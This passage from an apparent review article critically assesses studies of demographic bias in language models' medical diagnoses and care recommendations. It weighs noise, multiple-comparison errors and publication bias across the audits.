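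The depression results are extreme enough to need checking. None of the 720 answers for White women was depression, which implies that about half of the answers for White men were. The paper's odds ratio for Black men implies a rate of roughly a third. Since the average for Black patients was 62%, the rate for Black women must have been about 90%. It would be surprising if one word raised the rate from 0% to about 90% across ten configurations from five companies. An error that gave some groups a different clinical text could produce the same pattern. Another team could check for this by comparing the public vignettes word by word.

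It is also unclear which answer was right, so the experiment can show that the models diagnosed groups differently, but not which group they misdiagnosed. The paper describes the ambiguous cases as mainly consistent with anorexia. But the patient in the ambiguous vignette it prints has a poor appetite and flat mood after a stressful event, denies being preoccupied with food or weight, and has no problem with body image. Depression may be the better diagnosis for that patient.

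Random variation between runs does not explain the gaps. McCalla and colleagues reran 192 vignettes on eight configurations at a slightly different temperature, and 97.5% of the answers stayed the same. Half of the vignettes were clear cases and half were ambiguous, so at most 5% of the answers to the ambiguous ones changed.

The small number of cases is a bigger problem. The paper does not give the number of ambiguous clinical texts, but the design implies as few as three, one for each writing style. The regression allowed for differences between models but not between texts, so its narrow intervals apply only to how these models respond to a handful of texts, not to eating disorders in general.

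### Equal accuracy, different extra diagnoses

Pendse and colleagues tested six models on 97 psychiatric training cases, changing names, pronouns and descriptions to represent 39 demographic groups. The most accurate model, GPT-4o, gave at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases. Its accuracy was higher for women and lower for non-binary patients, and did not differ significantly by race.

GPT-4o also added diagnoses that were not in the answer key in 70.3% of cases, and some of these added diagnoses did vary with race. For example, it suggested antisocial behavior only for patients of color. An accuracy score that requires just one correct diagnosis would not show this difference.

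The more often a diagnosis appears, the more surprising it is if it appears only in patients of color. Suppose 80% of the variants described patients of color. A diagnosis that appeared three times at random would appear only in those patients about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). If it appeared 20 times, the chance would be about 1%.

### One answer in five changed

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 MedQA exam questions. They tested six models with six combinations of race and sex. Of the 5,400 answers, 1,097 (20.3%) differed from the model's answer to the question alone.

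The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, and Deb Purkayastha and colleagues did not report a noise floor, though they could probably have calculated one from their ten runs of each question. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured floors of up to 23.7% on other clinical tasks, so noise could account for much of the 20.3%.

The added phrase also caused problems. If a question did not begin with a patient description that the program recognized, the program gave the patient's age as 45. One prompt described "A 45-year-old white male" and then a 25-year-old woman with double vision. MedGemma 27B changed its answer to this question for four of the six phrases, including those describing a White woman and a Hispanic woman. Age matters here because the original answer was based partly on multiple sclerosis being common in young adults. Another question was about a study's statistics and had no patient.

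The paper's figures are also inconsistent. In its results table, the six models' change rates range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%. Each model answered the same number of questions, so this average should match the paper's 20.3% figure if both measure the same thing.

Nor does the paper report whether the new answers were right, or compare Black patients directly with White ones.

### Decisions in the emergency department

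The largest audits of medical decisions test recommendations for care rather than diagnoses. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) used 500 invented emergency cases, each written in 23 demographic versions and one version with no label. Nine models answered questions about urgency, testing, treatment and the need for a mental health assessment. The final paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 with 1,000 cases and more than 1.7 million answers, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. In that paper, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans for patients labeled as high-income.

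The differences varied greatly in size. In the 2024 version, GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for a homeless patient than for one with no label. The models together rated Black patients and four other groups as urgent only 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often, with p-values of 0.02. If the other 18 groups showed no significant difference, all five results would fail a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which would require the fifth-smallest p-value to be below 0.011. The larger 2025 study did correct for multiple tests, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the study's main patterns remained.

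The 2024 version tested each model once on each variant. This is less of a problem than for the changed exam answers, because random changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out in an average over 500 cases. But the study's overall "bias score" uses the absolute difference from the unlabeled patient, so chance differences in either direction count as bias, and even a fair model would score above zero.

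In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) collected even more answers, about two million, from only 100 cases. They tested 12 models on 34 versions of each case, with ten runs per version. In ambiguous cases, the models' rate of recommending a mental health referral was 7.7 percentage points lower for homeless patients than for patients with no sociodemographic label (95% interval 5.9 to 9.5). For Black transgender women, it was 12.2 points lower (10.3 to 14.0).

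Both differences are the reverse of those in the emergency audit, although some of the same researchers worked on both studies. The effect of income also reversed. Low-income patients received fewer tests in the 2024 audit, but the models in the dizziness study recommended brain imaging 4 points more often for them. It isn't clear whether the complaint, the models or the wording of the questions caused the reversals. A hospital cannot assume that a bias found for one complaint will have the same direction for another.

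### Why the results disagree

The table compares the studies that found differences.

| Audit | Models | Cases and versions | Outcome | Result, with 95% interval where available | Checks on noise and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zack and colleagues | GPT-4 | 19 cases, 8 versions | Rank of the correct diagnosis | Changed in 7 of 19 cases, with no group consistently worse | 25 runs per version; corrected tests |
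| Krieger and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50 notes, 2 versions | Rank of the correct diagnosis | Worse for women in 8, better in 3; largest gap 2.9 places (2.2 to 3.6) | 100 runs per version; corrected tests |
| McCalla and colleagues | 10 configurations | Possibly 3 ambiguous texts, 192 descriptions | Single diagnosis | Depression in 62% of Black and 25% of White patients; odds ratio 6.1 (5.1 to 7.2) | Partial rerun; corrected tests |
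| Pendse and colleagues | 6, mainly GPT-4o | 97 cases, 39 groups | Accuracy and extra diagnoses | Accuracy higher for women, no significant difference by race | The abstract mentions none |
| Deb Purkayastha and colleagues | 6 | 150 questions, 7 versions | Any change of answer | 20.3% changed | No noise floor reported |
| Omar and colleagues (emergency audit) | 9 | 500 cases, 24 versions; 1,000 cases in 2025 | Four kinds of decision | Urgency up 1.5 to 1.8 points for five groups (2024) | One run per version in 2024; corrected tests in 2025 |
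| Tessler and colleagues | 12 | 100 cases, 34 versions | Five yes-or-no decisions | Mental health referral down 12.2 points (10.3 to 14.0) for Black transgender women | 10 runs per version |

The studies disagree partly because they analyzed their data differently. The Zack and Krieger studies both tested each case separately and found significant differences in a sizable minority of cases. The radiology study by Horiuchi and colleagues averaged over 286 cases and found no more differences than chance would produce. Both results can be true of the same model, because effects in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

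Testing each case separately also makes a positive finding more likely as the number of runs grows, because almost any change of wording shifts a model's probabilities at least slightly. Neither study included a control edit, so some of the rankings may have changed because of the wording alone, not the patient's race or gender.

Ambiguity is the best-supported explanation. The eating-disorder models agreed on clear cases and diverged on vague ones, and the differences in the dizziness study shrank when the cases included clearer diagnostic information. This pattern would appear even if the model's bias were constant. Suppose a label halves the odds of the correct diagnosis. A probability of 50% would fall to 33%, a drop of 17 points, but a probability of 99% would fall to 98%, a drop of only 1 point.

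This helps explain why GPT-4 got a perfect score for every racial group on 45 textbook cases, while other audits found large differences. But difficulty alone doesn't produce a gap. The models often got the radiology cases wrong, yet their accuracy hardly varied with race or sex. The model probably also has to associate one of the competing diagnoses with a particular group, as it associates intracranial hypertension with young women.

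Results also differ by the kind of decision, but not in a consistent way. In the 2024 emergency audit, mental health assessment varied most with the patient's description and urgency varied least. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) gave four models ten psychiatric cases in which the patient's race was unstated, implied or stated. McCalla and colleagues summarize it as finding fairly stable diagnoses but worse treatment recommendations when the text indicated race. Their own experiment, however, found very large differences in diagnosis. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese models, also found that the bias depended on the task and the model; for example, Qwen rated women's need for pain medication lower. A hospital therefore can't use a reassuring result on diagnosis as evidence about treatment, or vice versa.

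### Are newer models fairer?

Young and Matthews suggest that the mixed results vary with the age of the models tested. The pain cases in Q-Pain allow a rough comparison over time. GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed significant differences between groups. In 2024, Poulain and colleagues ran eight later models on the same cases and found no significant difference in their overall tests, though some comparisons between pairs of groups were significant. In November 2026, Young and Matthews found no difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across their whole study.

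However, the statistical methods became stricter over the same period. With eight groups, five kinds of pain and eight models, Poulain and colleagues had 1,120 possible pairwise comparisons, and they used a significance threshold of 0.05 without correcting for multiple comparisons. Some of their findings also went in opposite directions, with Meditron less likely to offer Hispanic women pain medication in three kinds of pain and GPT-4 more likely to offer it to them after surgery. Researchers would have to run the old and new models through the same analysis to tell whether the models improved or only the methods changed.

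Other comparisons only partly support the idea that more advanced models are fairer. When Krieger and colleagues asked models to invent heart patients, GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of 15 conditions and the newer GPT-4o did so in 11. But in the eating-disorder experiment, the more advanced model of each pair was not consistently fairer. The odds ratio for depression in Black versus White patients was lowest for the smaller Llama model, at 2.69, and highest for the larger Mistral model, at 11.72.

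Models also differ so much that studies using different ones should be expected to disagree. In the pain audit, between 6% and 93% of answers recommended the high opioid dose for the same White man, depending on the configuration. The share of ambiguous eating-disorder cases diagnosed as anorexia ranged from 13% to 46%.

None of the diagnosis audits described here tested a model released in late 2026. *Hearsay* tested GPT-5.4, one of the newer systems, but with the images missing, so it did not measure accuracy. GPT-5.4 invented chest X-ray findings in 64% of answers for Black patients, 55% for White patients and 34% for patients described as brown.

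### What the count of positive studies means

The systematic review by Omar and colleagues found bias in 15 of 16 studies of gender and 10 of 11 studies of race. The count for race appears to be too high. The review's own table lists three of the 11 studies as finding no significant racial difference in what they measured, which leaves at most 8 that found bias. One of the three is the 45-case test of GPT-4, and another found a difference by age instead. The review covers only studies published up to July 2024, so all of its evidence concerns older models.

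Even an accurate count of the studies that found bias would be hard to interpret. Suppose 100 teams each audit a perfectly fair model and make 20 independent comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. About 64 teams will find at least one significant difference. If journals publish all of those studies but only half of the other 36, readers will see 82 audits, 78% of which report bias.
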